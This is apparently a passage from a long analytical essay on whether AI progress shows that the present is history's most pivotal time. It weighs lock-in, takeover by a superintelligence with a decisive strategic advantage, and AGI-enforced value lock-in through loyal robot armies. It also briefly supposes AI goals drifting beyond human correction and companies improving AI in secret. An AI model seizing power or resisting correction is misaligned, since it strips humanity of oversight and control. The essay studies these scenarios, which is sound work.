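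Seven decades is a tiny sample. If two of them count as alarms, the assumptions behind the 33% estimate give a 90% chance that the true rate is between 11% and 60%, so the highest possible ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 9. If none do, the same range for the rate is 0.6% to 31%, and the highest ratio could be anywhere from 3 to more than 150. The decades are also not independent. Simon and Minsky were prominent optimists in both of the decades that count as alarms, so it may be fairer to treat them as one alarm, which gives a rate of 2/9 and a ratio of at most 4.5. The 2010s might not belong on the list if transformative AI arrives around 2030, but dropping them only changes the highest ratio from 3 to 2.7 with two alarms, and from 9 to 8 with none.

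The choice of decades as the unit matters more. Counting seventy years without an alarm would give a rate of 1/72 and allow a ratio of 72, but it would overstate the evidence. Computers that couldn't do a lawyer's or an engineer's work in 1963 were not going to do it in 1964 either, so counting each year separately adds almost no information.

The figure of 9 has a deeper problem. Past machines never came close to professional level across many fields, so we can't learn from the past how long such performance can last without anything transformative following. If AI does very well on tests from now on, but turning this into general ability takes another forty years, most of the coming decades will be false alarms of this kind, and the absence of such alarms in the twentieth century will not have helped us predict them.

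### Did the old alarms rest on the same kind of evidence?

Whether the record should worry us depends on why the early researchers were wrong. On one view, the people who build AI have a lasting bias. Those who think a problem is nearly solved are more likely to work on it and talk about it in public, as the patterns in the corrected dataset suggest, and being wrong doesn't necessarily correct the bias. Forty-one years after the lecture, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon 1998).

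On the other view, the early researchers had very little to go on. They reasoned from a few demonstrations on small problems, with no measurements over time and no experience of what happened when the problems grew. Today's forecasters have years of both. The bias doesn't look permanent either. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and in the past few years both specialists and superforecasters have mostly underestimated progress. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that during 2025 analysts even came to expect slower progress, because more than two-thirds of the gains from the newest kind of model seemed to come from letting it think for longer, and the supply of chips would soon limit that approach.

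The second view is right about the measurements. Nobody in 1957 could have drawn METR's curve, and quoting Simon doesn't answer it. But the recent underestimates don't cancel the old overestimates. Recent forecasters have been too cautious about what AI will score next year, whereas Simon, Good and Minsky were wrong about what success at one kind of problem implies for all the others. That question is still open (AI has still not clearly organised a birthday party, for example), so today's forecasters have no better record on it.

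An expert's confident date deserves little weight by itself, and a ratio of 3 may be generous. Broad measured performance deserves more weight. Multiplying 3 by 9 to get a ratio of 27 would be wrong, because current experts' confidence rests largely on those measurements.

These ratios apply to the claim that transformative AI is near, and the effect on the hinge hypothesis is smaller. Suppose, as in the earlier example with invented figures, that transformative AI has a 90% chance of being near if the hinge is now and a 30% chance if it isn't, and that AI progress bears on the hinge hypothesis only through whether transformative AI is near. Evidence with the full ratio of 9 would then have a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/9, or 0.91, if the hinge is now and 0.3 + 0.7/9, or 0.38, if it isn't, which gives a ratio of only 2.4 for the hinge hypothesis. For evidence with a ratio of 3, the same calculation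 gives 1.75.

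## Would transformative AI lock in the long-run future?

Even if transformative AI arrives within a few years, that alone won't make this the most pivotal time in history. That depends less on how much AI changes than on whether anyone can undo the changes. The industrial revolution changed how almost everyone lives, but it left later generations with plenty to decide. If AI brings a bigger change and still leaves the future open, some later century could easily be more decisive. Lock-in would rule that out, because people who live after it can hardly change where history is heading.

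Once lock-in is possible, even a small chance of it each year makes a much later pivotal time unlikely. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Shulman considers a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that civilisation settles into a permanent state, through either lock-in or extinction. At that rate, the chance that civilisation has not yet settled falls to about 37% after 1,000 years and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000 years. An earlier pivotal time is still possible, though. MacAskill notes that people who lived before a lock-in could have been very influential if they shaped the values of the generation that carried it out.

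### Complete and partial lock-in

*AGI and Lock-In*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, says that lock-in happens when real uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run gives way to much less uncertainty. This is the best definition MacAskill knows, and he discusses it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The definition doesn't require anything to stay fixed. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence, its government might later change beyond recognition, but which country it was could still affect the distant future. The definition also covers rulers who could give up power but never will.

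*What is lock-in?* describes a stricter definition that Riedel had used earlier. It requires a single AGI authority at the top of the world order, with values that don't change over time.

A looser definition makes lock-in more likely, but also makes it weaker support for the hinge hypothesis. An event that removes a third of the uncertainty about the long run leaves two-thirds for people to settle later. A lock-in has to be nearly complete to rule out a more decisive time in the future.

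### The route through a single superintelligence

In the best-known route to complete lock-in, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, an AI system improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. After that, a single set of goals determines the future.

Bostrom was more tentative than this outline suggests. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that human-level AI "might perhaps fairly soon thereafter" lead to superintelligence, and that the first superintelligence "might well" get a decisive advantage.

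MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe what such an advantage could look like in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought working note. The first group to build superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, quickly raise its own army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and sabotage rival AI projects. They call this scenario speculative. How likely it is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how far the leading group can manage without outside suppliers.

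The effect of a small lead depends on whether growth is accelerating. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, includes a simple model of two economies on the same growth path, one of them slightly ahead. The ratio of their sizes at time t is:

ratio = e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

Here c is the leader's head start and n describes the shape of growth. If n is 1, growth is exponential, like money earning a fixed rate of interest. If n is more than 1, the growth rate keeps rising. The table shows how many times larger the leader is with a head start of one unit of time.

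| Shape of growth | Leader's size at t = 1 | Leader's size at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate falls (n = 1/2) | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Growth rate is constant (n = 1) | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| Growth rate rises (n = 2) | 20 times | 148 times |

With a constant growth rate, the leader never pulls further ahead in relative terms. If the growth rate keeps rising, a modest head start soon becomes an overwhelming lead, even though the follower goes through the same stages a little later.

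In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI's intelligence will accelerate in this way. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that the slowest part of the research process holds back the rest, and that chips are approaching physical limits. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady gains in performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that research effort could grow fast enough to make up for this. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. They think AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

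The evidence so far supports a much milder acceleration than the one in the Bostrom-Yudkowsky story, in which a takeover happens within days or weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. No company seems to have a decisive lead, since Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP in the same month. But a company with a small lead could still pull away if growth keeps accelerating, so the close race today is only weak evidence against this route.

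### Lock-in without a sudden takeover

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument doesn't need an AI system that becomes superintelligent within weeks. It works even if AGI arrives gradually, as long as somebody powerful then wants to make a set of values permanent. MacAskill explains how this might work for a dominant country, company or alliance with a constitution it wants to preserve:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
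2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working systems learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Human institutions can preserve a text exactly, but not the people who understood and believed in it. An AGI's goals are stored as data, so they can be preserved as exactly as the text.

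Exact copying also makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose a regime keeps five copies and compares them regularly, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks. The chance that a majority are corrupted at once is about 1 in 100,000, and more copies would reduce it further. This protects only against independent errors. If the original AGI misunderstood the constitution, every copy would share that misunderstanding.

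The outside threats that ended past regimes, such as foreign armies, rebellions, natural disasters and new technologies, could disappear. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and a loyal robot army would make rebellion hopeless. Advanced AI could predict and manage most natural disasters. New inventions would stop causing upheaval once there was nothing important left to invent, a state that MacAskill calls technological maturity.

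*AGI and Lock-In* is mainly about what is feasible, and says much less about what is likely. It argues that people with AGI could preserve detailed values without losing any information, and could build institutions that would very probably keep pursuing them. Such an institution could last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, but this doesn't tell us how likely they are to agree.

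### MacAskill's change of view

MacAskill has come to take the prospect of lock-in much more seriously. In 2019 he called it an extraordinary claim that almost everything about the fate of the universe is decided at one point in time and that this point is basically now. In 2025 he thought it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes would have effects lasting for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future.

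One reason is that MacAskill now thinks the founding of a world government and the settlement of other solar systems could both follow soon after AGI. In 2019 he counted these events among the possible later hinges, and in the 2022 chapter he thought that humans might remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If AI brings these events forward, they would be part of a present hinge instead of a later one.

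The other reason is that he expects powerful people to use the technology. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them, and loyal machines would remove that check. Very rapid change would also give governments good reasons to tighten control temporarily, for instance to stop terrorists from making biological weapons. MacAskill adds that rulers who expected to live indefinitely would want to keep power indefinitely, even if they didn't care about ideology.

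People would also have to make decisions quickly, because faster technological progress doesn't make them think faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Having less time makes mistakes more likely, though only some of them would be permanent.

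MacAskill's historical examples are much stronger evidence that rulers often try to entrench their values than that they succeed. One of his examples is Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned at the stake. A few years later, Elizabeth I was executing Catholics. The policy reversed because Mary died and could not control her successor's beliefs. MacAskill thinks AI could remove both of these limits.

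### What could keep the future open?

If several countries or companies have powerful AI at the same time, perhaps no single set of goals will prevail. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential parts for making chips, until the leading country shared its technology. They think a private company is the least likely to take over the world, because its government has far more military power and can step in.

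But rival powers could permanently divide the future between them. They could sign a treaty and build robot armies that obey it, so that neither could break it even if both came to regret it. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power keeps whatever it holds. If nobody can conquer a settled star system, the first settlers may keep it forever. MacAskill concedes that defenders have had the advantage before, with castles and then with trenches, and that attackers eventually overcame it. The balance would be permanent only if defence still had the advantage once there were no new weapons left to invent.

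An AGI's values might also drift. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and new experiences can change them. If an AGI's values work the same way, it may be impossible to let it learn while keeping its goals exactly the same. A regime could avoid drift by continually replacing its AI workforce with copies of one loyal version, but those copies might cope badly with a changing world. As a compromise, the regime could use the original version to check later ones, but the original would then have to judge situations it was never trained for.

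Drift in an AGI's goals is a more serious objection to permanent control by a chosen set of values than to lock-in in general. If an AGI slowly came to enforce goals nobody intended, humans might still be unable to stop it. The regime's founders would have failed, but later generations would have no more influence than if the founders had succeeded.

Slow adoption is mainly a reason to expect lock-in later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, where researchers have to wait for trial results. Institutions also have fixed schedules. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. AI has had only modest effects on company profits so far, which also suggests that its impact can lag far behind its capabilities. Rivals would have time to catch up during a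 delay of 20 years. If the delay lasted 200 years, people who aren't yet born would make the decisive choices, which would count against the claim that the hinge is now, even if lock-in eventually happened.

People could also decide to keep the future open. MacAskill and Hadshar recommend that any international AGI project start with a temporary agreement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years. They hope that people will design better institutions later, with AI's help. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began with this kind of temporary agreement.

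However, there are reasons to lock in some things early. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* makes a case for letting people strike some binding deals before an intelligence explosion, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. People tend to agree on terms that benefit everyone when they face that uncertainty, whereas later they could use their bargaining power instead. The proposal would cap the share of future resources that anyone could stake, and would let people cancel deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

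Temporary arrangements may also be hard to end. A liberal government that gave up power would risk a later fascist takeover, and a fascist government would fear a later liberal one, so both have a reason to stay in power longer. Keeping the future open would also require some lasting protection, because somebody would have to stop every other group from locking it in. The result might be a limited lock-in of rules against further lock-in, with most other questions left undecided.

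### Possible, soon and lasting

The probability that lock-in becomes technically possible is easy to confuse with the probability that somebody brings it about soon after transformative AI arrives, and with the probability that it lasts. The published estimates cover the first much better than the other two.

| Question | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI arrive? | Forecasters on the website Metaculus, as MacAskill quoted them in August 2025 | 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100 |
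| Would AGI make lasting lock-in feasible? | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Yes, for a wide variety of values |
| Will very extensive control over the future become possible this century? | MacAskill, 2025 | "Fairly likely" |
| Will anyone try to exert that control once it is possible? | MacAskill, 2025 | "Fairly likely" |
| If humans stop being the main force in world events, can whatever replaces them create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation? | Karnofsky, 2021 | At least 50% |
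| How long could a locked-in institution last? | Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Millions of years and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's powers set it up and let it defend itself |

None of these figures is the probability that lock-in will follow within a few decades of AGI and then last. Suppose there is an 80% chance that lock-in becomes possible this century, a 40% chance that somebody then achieves it within a few decades, and a 25% chance that, once achieved, it lasts a million years. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 8%, which is a tenth of the first figure.

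The closest thing to an overall estimate comes from MacAskill, who thinks the expected variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century. This could mean a one in three chance of complete lock-in, with everything otherwise staying as open as before, or a certain but partial lock-in that removes a third of the variance. The first reading gives much more support to the claim that we live at a pivotal time, because under the second most of the future is still undecided when the century ends.

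MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He also thinks extinction would have less effect on the long-run future than people usually assume. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he sees a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees around a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On these estimates, our region would stay empty in only about a quarter of the cases where humans go extinct.

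The probability that a lock-in lasts is the hardest of the three to support with evidence. For an institution to have an even chance of surviving a million years, its average annual risk of collapse must be below about 1 in 1.4 million. MacAskill responds that rulers don't need to start with that much security. A government that is safe for ten years can use that time to make itself safe for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

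For this to work, the chance of success has to rise at each stage. Starting from ten years, it takes 17 stages to pass a million years. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 0.9^17, or about 17%. At 99% per stage, it would be about 84%. Copying and error correction are good reasons to expect later stages to be safer, but no institution has yet gone through even the first few stages with AGI.

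MacAskill suggests that one attempt to lock in the long-run future may already be under way. The American founders wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries, and John Adams, the second US president, expected American institutions to survive "for thousands of years". If the United States builds superintelligence first and makes those values permanent, the founders will have helped steer the distant future, even though they died long before AI.

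Karnofsky's case for this century's importance depends partly on lock-in, which he considers one of the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". The mechanisms that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe make lock-in a serious possibility, but one could still reasonably assign a very wide range of probabilities to its happening soon and lasting.

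### Can the hinge's improbability count against lock-in?

MacAskill also runs the argument in reverse, as a modus tollens. If the Bostrom-Yudkowsky story is true and people now can influence how it goes, then this is the most influential time ever. Anyone who finds that conclusion too incredible to accept must reject the story.

The inference is valid, but it puts a strict limit only on lock-in that people now can steer. For lock-in in general, the limit is:

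P(lock-in soon) ≤ P(hinge now) / P(hinge now, if lock-in is soon)

Suppose the hinge hypothesis has a probability of 1%, the top of MacAskill's 2019 range. If an early lock-in would certainly make our time the hinge, then early lock-in can't be more than 1% likely. If it would do so only one time in ten, perhaps because people now can rarely affect the result, the limit rises to 10%. MacAskill acknowledged in his reply to Ord that a lock-in might be likely even though people now could do nothing about it.

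The same formula shows how far MacAskill's later estimate is from his earlier one. If we read the one-third reduction in variance as a one in three chance of complete lock-in, and keep the 1% probability that this is the hinge, then the probability that this is the hinge given an early lock-in is at most 3%. That is possible if earlier generations had the decisive influence, or if hardly anyone can steer what is coming. Otherwise, either the 1% is too low or the lock-in he expects is only partial.

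Ord objected that MacAskill's way of setting the prior "proves too much", because it would let us conclude, almost without looking at the evidence, that neither extinction nor permanent lock-in will happen in the next century. Ord compared this to Bostrom's thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher, who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories of the universe because the one with more observers must be right.

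MacAskill's prior for being among the million most influential people is ten billion times lower if a trillion trillion people are still to come than if a hundred trillion are. If we applied the reverse inference to these priors, we would have to conclude that adding people around distant stars makes steerable lock-in ten billion times less likely, even though nothing about computers, armies or governments had changed.

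The reverse inference works better when the low probability comes from what we know about our own time and from people's poor record of judging how important their own times are. We then have reason to demand good evidence for each step towards lock-in, and more for the later steps, where the arguments are least tested, but the inference still doesn't show which step is wrong. If researchers showed that a group with AGI could keep its goals stable and hold off every rival, we would have to raise our estimate of the chance of lock-in, however many people are still to be born.

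## Would we see the same evidence if the hinge came later?

If transformative AI arrives soon but leaves the future open, people will see the same benchmark scores and AI-written proofs as they would if they lived at the hinge. So how strongly these results support a present hinge depends on how plausible the alternatives are and how likely such AI progress would be in each case.

### Five alternatives to a present hinge

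The table divides "the hinge is not now" into five possible worlds. "Today's AI evidence" refers to the long time horizons, the nearly perfect benchmark scores, the mathematical proofs and the faster progress at Anthropic.

| World | What happens | Probability of today's AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A: stall | AI progress stops well short of transformative AI, which comes much later | Low, because the evidence would be a false alarm |
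| B: normal technology | AI keeps improving and slowly transforms the economy, but locks nothing in | About the same as at a present hinge |
| C: later hinge | Transformative AI arrives now, but a later event matters more | About the same |
| D: past hinge | Transformative AI arrives now, but people in the past had more leverage | About the same |
| E: no hinge | Transformative AI arrives now, but no single time stands out | About the same |

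To avoid double counting, we put every case in which AI stalls into the first row, even if the hinge was in the past or there is no hinge. So in the other four worlds, AI advances on the same schedule as it would at a present hinge.

### If AI stalls

Technologies sometimes stop improving after long, steady progress. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) give two examples. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases were too costly and mostly pointless. Aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s because demand shifted towards fuel efficiency, and the airspeed record that the SR-71 Blackbird set in 1976 still stands. Someone who saw only the early progress in either case couldn't have told where it would level off.

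Kapoor and Narayanan also describe the history of AI as a ladder with an unknown number of rungs. At each rung, researchers have been very bad at predicting how far the current methods would take them, and predictions that the methods are running out have been no better. In an earlier article, Kapoor and Narayanan suggested that developers might already have finished scaling up language models, but progress has since sped up.

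The probability of seeing today's evidence if AI progress stalls is the false alarm rate. Seven decades without broad, near-professional performance gave a rough estimate of one in nine, so 0.1 is reasonable here.

### If AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known account of a world where AI matters a great deal but locks nothing in. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound effects. But they argue that these effects will take decades, because AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and deployment is slow. Their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, describes four stages. Developers create a new capability, then build it into a product. Users learn to work with the product, and finally organisations and laws adapt. The last stage can take a very long time. Air traffic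 control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising it. Users can also be slow to change how they work. In 2025, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they don't expect AI to take control, because they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, using ordinary engineering methods such as audits, restricted access and automatic shutdowns. They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who use AI. For example, they predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams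 at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

On this view, we should expect impressive AI results. AI as Normal Technology says that a new breakthrough should not make readers more sceptical of its thesis, because the thesis predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Kapoor and Narayanan do name results that would count against the thesis, so it is not protected from all evidence. They say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

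*AI as Normal Technology* appeared within weeks of *AI 2027*, its main rival, but the two sides expect much the same from the next few years. In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for predictions about the near future on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find hardly any. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes what they agreed on. Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best human experts on every benchmark in the main developers' latest technical reports. Such a result would therefore do little to show which side is right.

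Ordinary economic data doesn't settle the question either. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who had found that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Thompson thought this fit a normal general-purpose technology. But in the *AI 2027* view, AI will also behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, including learning new tasks and working independently. A calm economy in 2026 therefore fits both views.

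At least one shared prediction already looks wrong. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, AI did so more than two years earlier, with the proofs of autumn 2026. The proofs count somewhat more against Kapoor and Narayanan, because the *AI 2027* side agreed to this part of the statement "only barely".

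The two sides disagree mainly about what happens later. When they signed the statement, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think strong AGI would have to learn from experience in the real world, which limits how fast it can come. They concede that their view will have failed if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to AI progress.

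Something irreversible could also happen even if the economy changes slowly. Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but not their view of the dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their answer is better defences throughout society, which is a separate argument from slow adoption. This world requires both slow economic change and no irreversible event, and evidence of slow adoption supports only the first.

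### If a later event matters more

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* lists several events that could make a later time more influential than ours:

- A final world war could leave a single global culture.
- One religion could outcompete both atheism and all other religions. Religious fundamentalists have more children than atheists, and religiosity is partly heritable, so their share of the population could keep growing.
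- A world government could adopt a constitution that constrains everything afterwards.
- People could begin to settle other solar systems, and later other galaxies.

Settling other solar systems could give a later generation enormous leverage. MacAskill imagines governments or companies buying star systems at auction, much as the United States bought the Louisiana territory, now almost a quarter of its land, for about $250 million in today's money. If settling a star system pays off only after a very long time, and most bidders care little about the distant future, a patient buyer could acquire vast influence cheaply. Nations might instead race to claim the systems or fight over them.

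The period in which such events could happen may be long. MacAskill points out that even after people leave Earth, they may stay within the solar system for a long time. Light takes only about an hour to cross the asteroid belt, so one group could still communicate with everyone else and influence them. He also thinks that if the hinge lies in the future, it is probably for a reason nobody has thought of yet.

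All of these events could still happen if AI came early. Someone who lives a few centuries before the first auction of star systems could easily see machines prove theorems and speed up AI research. If nine more events as momentous as AI's arrival are still to come, and each of the ten is equally likely to matter most, there is only a 10% chance that AI's arrival matters most.

That reasoning is weaker if AI greatly accelerates everything else. If a world government and space settlement follow soon after AGI, as MacAskill now thinks they could, several of the ten events could fall within this century. Whether they count as "now" depends on the question. A historian could reasonably treat 2030 and 2080 as the same time, but a donor deciding whether to spend money this year or invest it for fifty years has to distinguish between them.

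### If the hinge is past, or there is none

MacAskill's candidates for a past hinge include the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, the founding of the United Nations and the Cold War. He doubts that many people at such times knew enough to use their influence well. But if one of these events settled which country and which values would dominate when AI arrived, it could have mattered more than anything people do now. Today's AI progress would then be just as likely as if the hinge were now, because those earlier choices would affect the distant future through AI. Other possible past hinges, such as the Axial age, have no obvious connection with AI.

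There may also be no time that stands out. Leverage could rise slowly as people learn more and then level off, or go up and down without a clear peak. MacAskill thinks the general features of our time, such as fast growth and life on a single planet, would support the claim that any time in the next few centuries is as influential as today. If he's right, AI could arrive in 2030 and still be one of many important events over several hundred years.

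### Averaging over the worlds

The probability of the evidence if the hinge is not now is an average over all these worlds, with each world weighted by how probable it was before we saw the evidence:

P(evidence, if the hinge is not now) = sum of [weight of each world × P(evidence, if we live in that world)]

The weights must add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that we give a stall a weight of 0.6, normal technology 0.25 and a later hinge 0.15, and ignore the other two worlds for now. Suppose too that today's evidence has a probability of 0.1 in a stall and 0.9 everywhere else, including at a present hinge. The average is:

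0.6 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.42

The likelihood ratio for a present hinge is 0.9/0.42, or about 2.1. Almost all of the difference comes from the stall. The evidence is nine times as likely under a present hinge as under a stall, but no more likely than under normal technology or a later hinge.

The ratio therefore depends heavily on the total weight of the other worlds, but not on how we divide that weight among them. If we moved all of the 0.4 to a past hinge, the ratio would still be 2.1. If a stall had a weight of 0.95 and the other worlds shared 0.05, the average would fall to 0.14 and the ratio would rise to about 6.4.

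Better evidence of AI progress can raise the ratio only up to a limit. Suppose the evidence becomes so clear that it could never appear in a stall. As long as it is equally likely at a present hinge and in every world where AI advances on the same schedule, the ratio is then:

highest possible ratio = 1 / (total weight of the worlds where AI advances on the same schedule)

| Weight on a stall | Weight on the other worlds | Ratio from today's evidence | Highest possible ratio |
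|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.4 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.3 | 100 |

MacAskill's ratio of 100 was for any evidence that a time seems pivotal. Evidence from AI progress could reach that ratio only if, assuming the hinge is not now, we had been 99% sure that AI would stall and a stall could never produce such evidence. Few people who followed AI even ten years ago would have been that sure.

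AI progress is therefore stronger evidence of a present hinge for people who didn't expect it. Someone who always expected transformative AI in the 2030s, whether or not it locked anything in, learns little about the hinge from signs that it is coming. Someone who thought it was centuries away learns more, but probably also started with a lower prior on a present hinge, since an early AI transition is one of the main ways the hinge could be now.

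The limit also explains why each new AI result adds less than the one before. In the first illustration, today's evidence reduces the weight on a stall from 60% to 14%, while normal technology rises to 54% and a later hinge to 32%. Suppose a second result has the same probabilities as the first and is independent of it within each world. Its ratio is about 1.15, which brings the combined ratio to 2.45, close to the limit of 2.5. Multiplying the first result's ratio of 2.14 by itself would wrongly give about 4.6, which is above the limit.

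These new weights are the right ones for judging the next piece of evidence, but not the AI progress that produced them. If someone concludes from AI progress that a stall is unlikely, and then uses that low weight to calculate how strongly the same progress supports a present hinge, they will get a ratio close to 1 and underestimate the support.

### What would separate a present hinge from the other worlds?

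To get past the limit, we need evidence that is less likely in worlds where AI arrives on schedule but the hinge is not now. More capability tests won't provide much of it. Kapoor and Narayanan want to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI systems that carry out tasks, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform a field. They think transformative effects require such abilities but don't always follow from them, so the warnings would mostly be evidence against a stall. According to Asterisk, they are also working with the *AI 2027* team on measurements that could distinguish between the futures the two groups describe.

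AI research that continues to accelerate without human researchers would be a better sign. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, compares an AI system that can develop its own successor to a 3D printer able to print itself a finer print head without outside technology. Clark wrote in May that no such technology had ever existed but it could arrive within two years. So far METR has seen only part of this at Anthropic, where AI speeds up research but cannot yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts.

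Self-sustaining research would be strong evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology, as Kapoor and Narayanan more or less accept, but much weaker evidence against a later hinge. People could automate science in 2028 and still leave their descendants to decide who owns other star systems.

Concentrated power would be better evidence against a later hinge, especially if one company or country had a lead that its rivals could not close. Nobody has such a lead in late 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the core techniques for building AI are well known and that rivals, particularly states, can match the best systems within months. AI also has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A lead of a few months would matter more if AI research began to sustain itself, so it is best to judge these two signs together.

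The most direct sign that the hinge is now would be a commitment that nobody could later undo, such as a constitution enforced by loyal machines or a binding division of space among the great powers. No government has made one. Both sides in the Asterisk statement agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. The *AI 2027* side thinks it may eventually make sense to hand over important decisions, once researchers have rigorously shown that the systems are safe. If governments began to hand over such decisions irreversibly, the case for a present hinge would become much stronger.

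The next table gives invented probabilities for two of these signs. The weights are those left after today's evidence in the first illustration.

| World | Weight | Self-sustaining AI research appears soon | Someone makes an irreversible commitment soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present hinge | (not part of the average) | 50% | 30% |
| Stall | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Normal technology | 54% | 5% | 1% |
| Later hinge | 32% | 40% | 5% |
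| Likelihood ratio for a present hinge | | 3.2 | 13 |

The irreversible commitment is the less likely of the two if the hinge is now, but its ratio is much higher because it would hardly ever happen in the other three worlds. The ratio would be lower if we gave some weight to a past hinge. Earlier generations might have settled who would be in a position to make the commitment, in which case we would see it made even though the most influential time had passed.

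Nobody has seen these signs yet, but this is only weak evidence against a present hinge, because most of them would probably come late. If there was a 10% chance of seeing an irreversible commitment by now at a present hinge, and a 1% chance otherwise, not seeing one multiplies the odds of a present hinge by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Some signs could also appear without the public knowing. Both sides in the joint statement warn that a company might go through rapid, self-sustaining improvement in secret, and Anthropic has already redacted much of what METR learned about the pace of research at the company.

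## Does an eventful era give people more leverage?

An era is eventful if much that matters for the long run happens in it, whether or not people can steer what happens. Most people in an extremely eventful era could therefore have very little leverage. For example, a government could hand its army to machines that nobody can ever dismiss, and almost everyone alive might have no say in the decision. Progress in AI is mainly evidence about how eventful our era is. It is much weaker evidence about whether an extra person or an extra million dollars can change what happens.

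MacAskill's hunter-gatherer, who could have shaped the whole human future without knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but had very little leverage. Shulman has argued that real hunter-gatherers could do more to speed up technology than people can today. MacAskill replies in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that they couldn't have known that inventing things would help the distant future. He adds that before the seventeenth century people didn't even have the concept of expected value, the average of an act's possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

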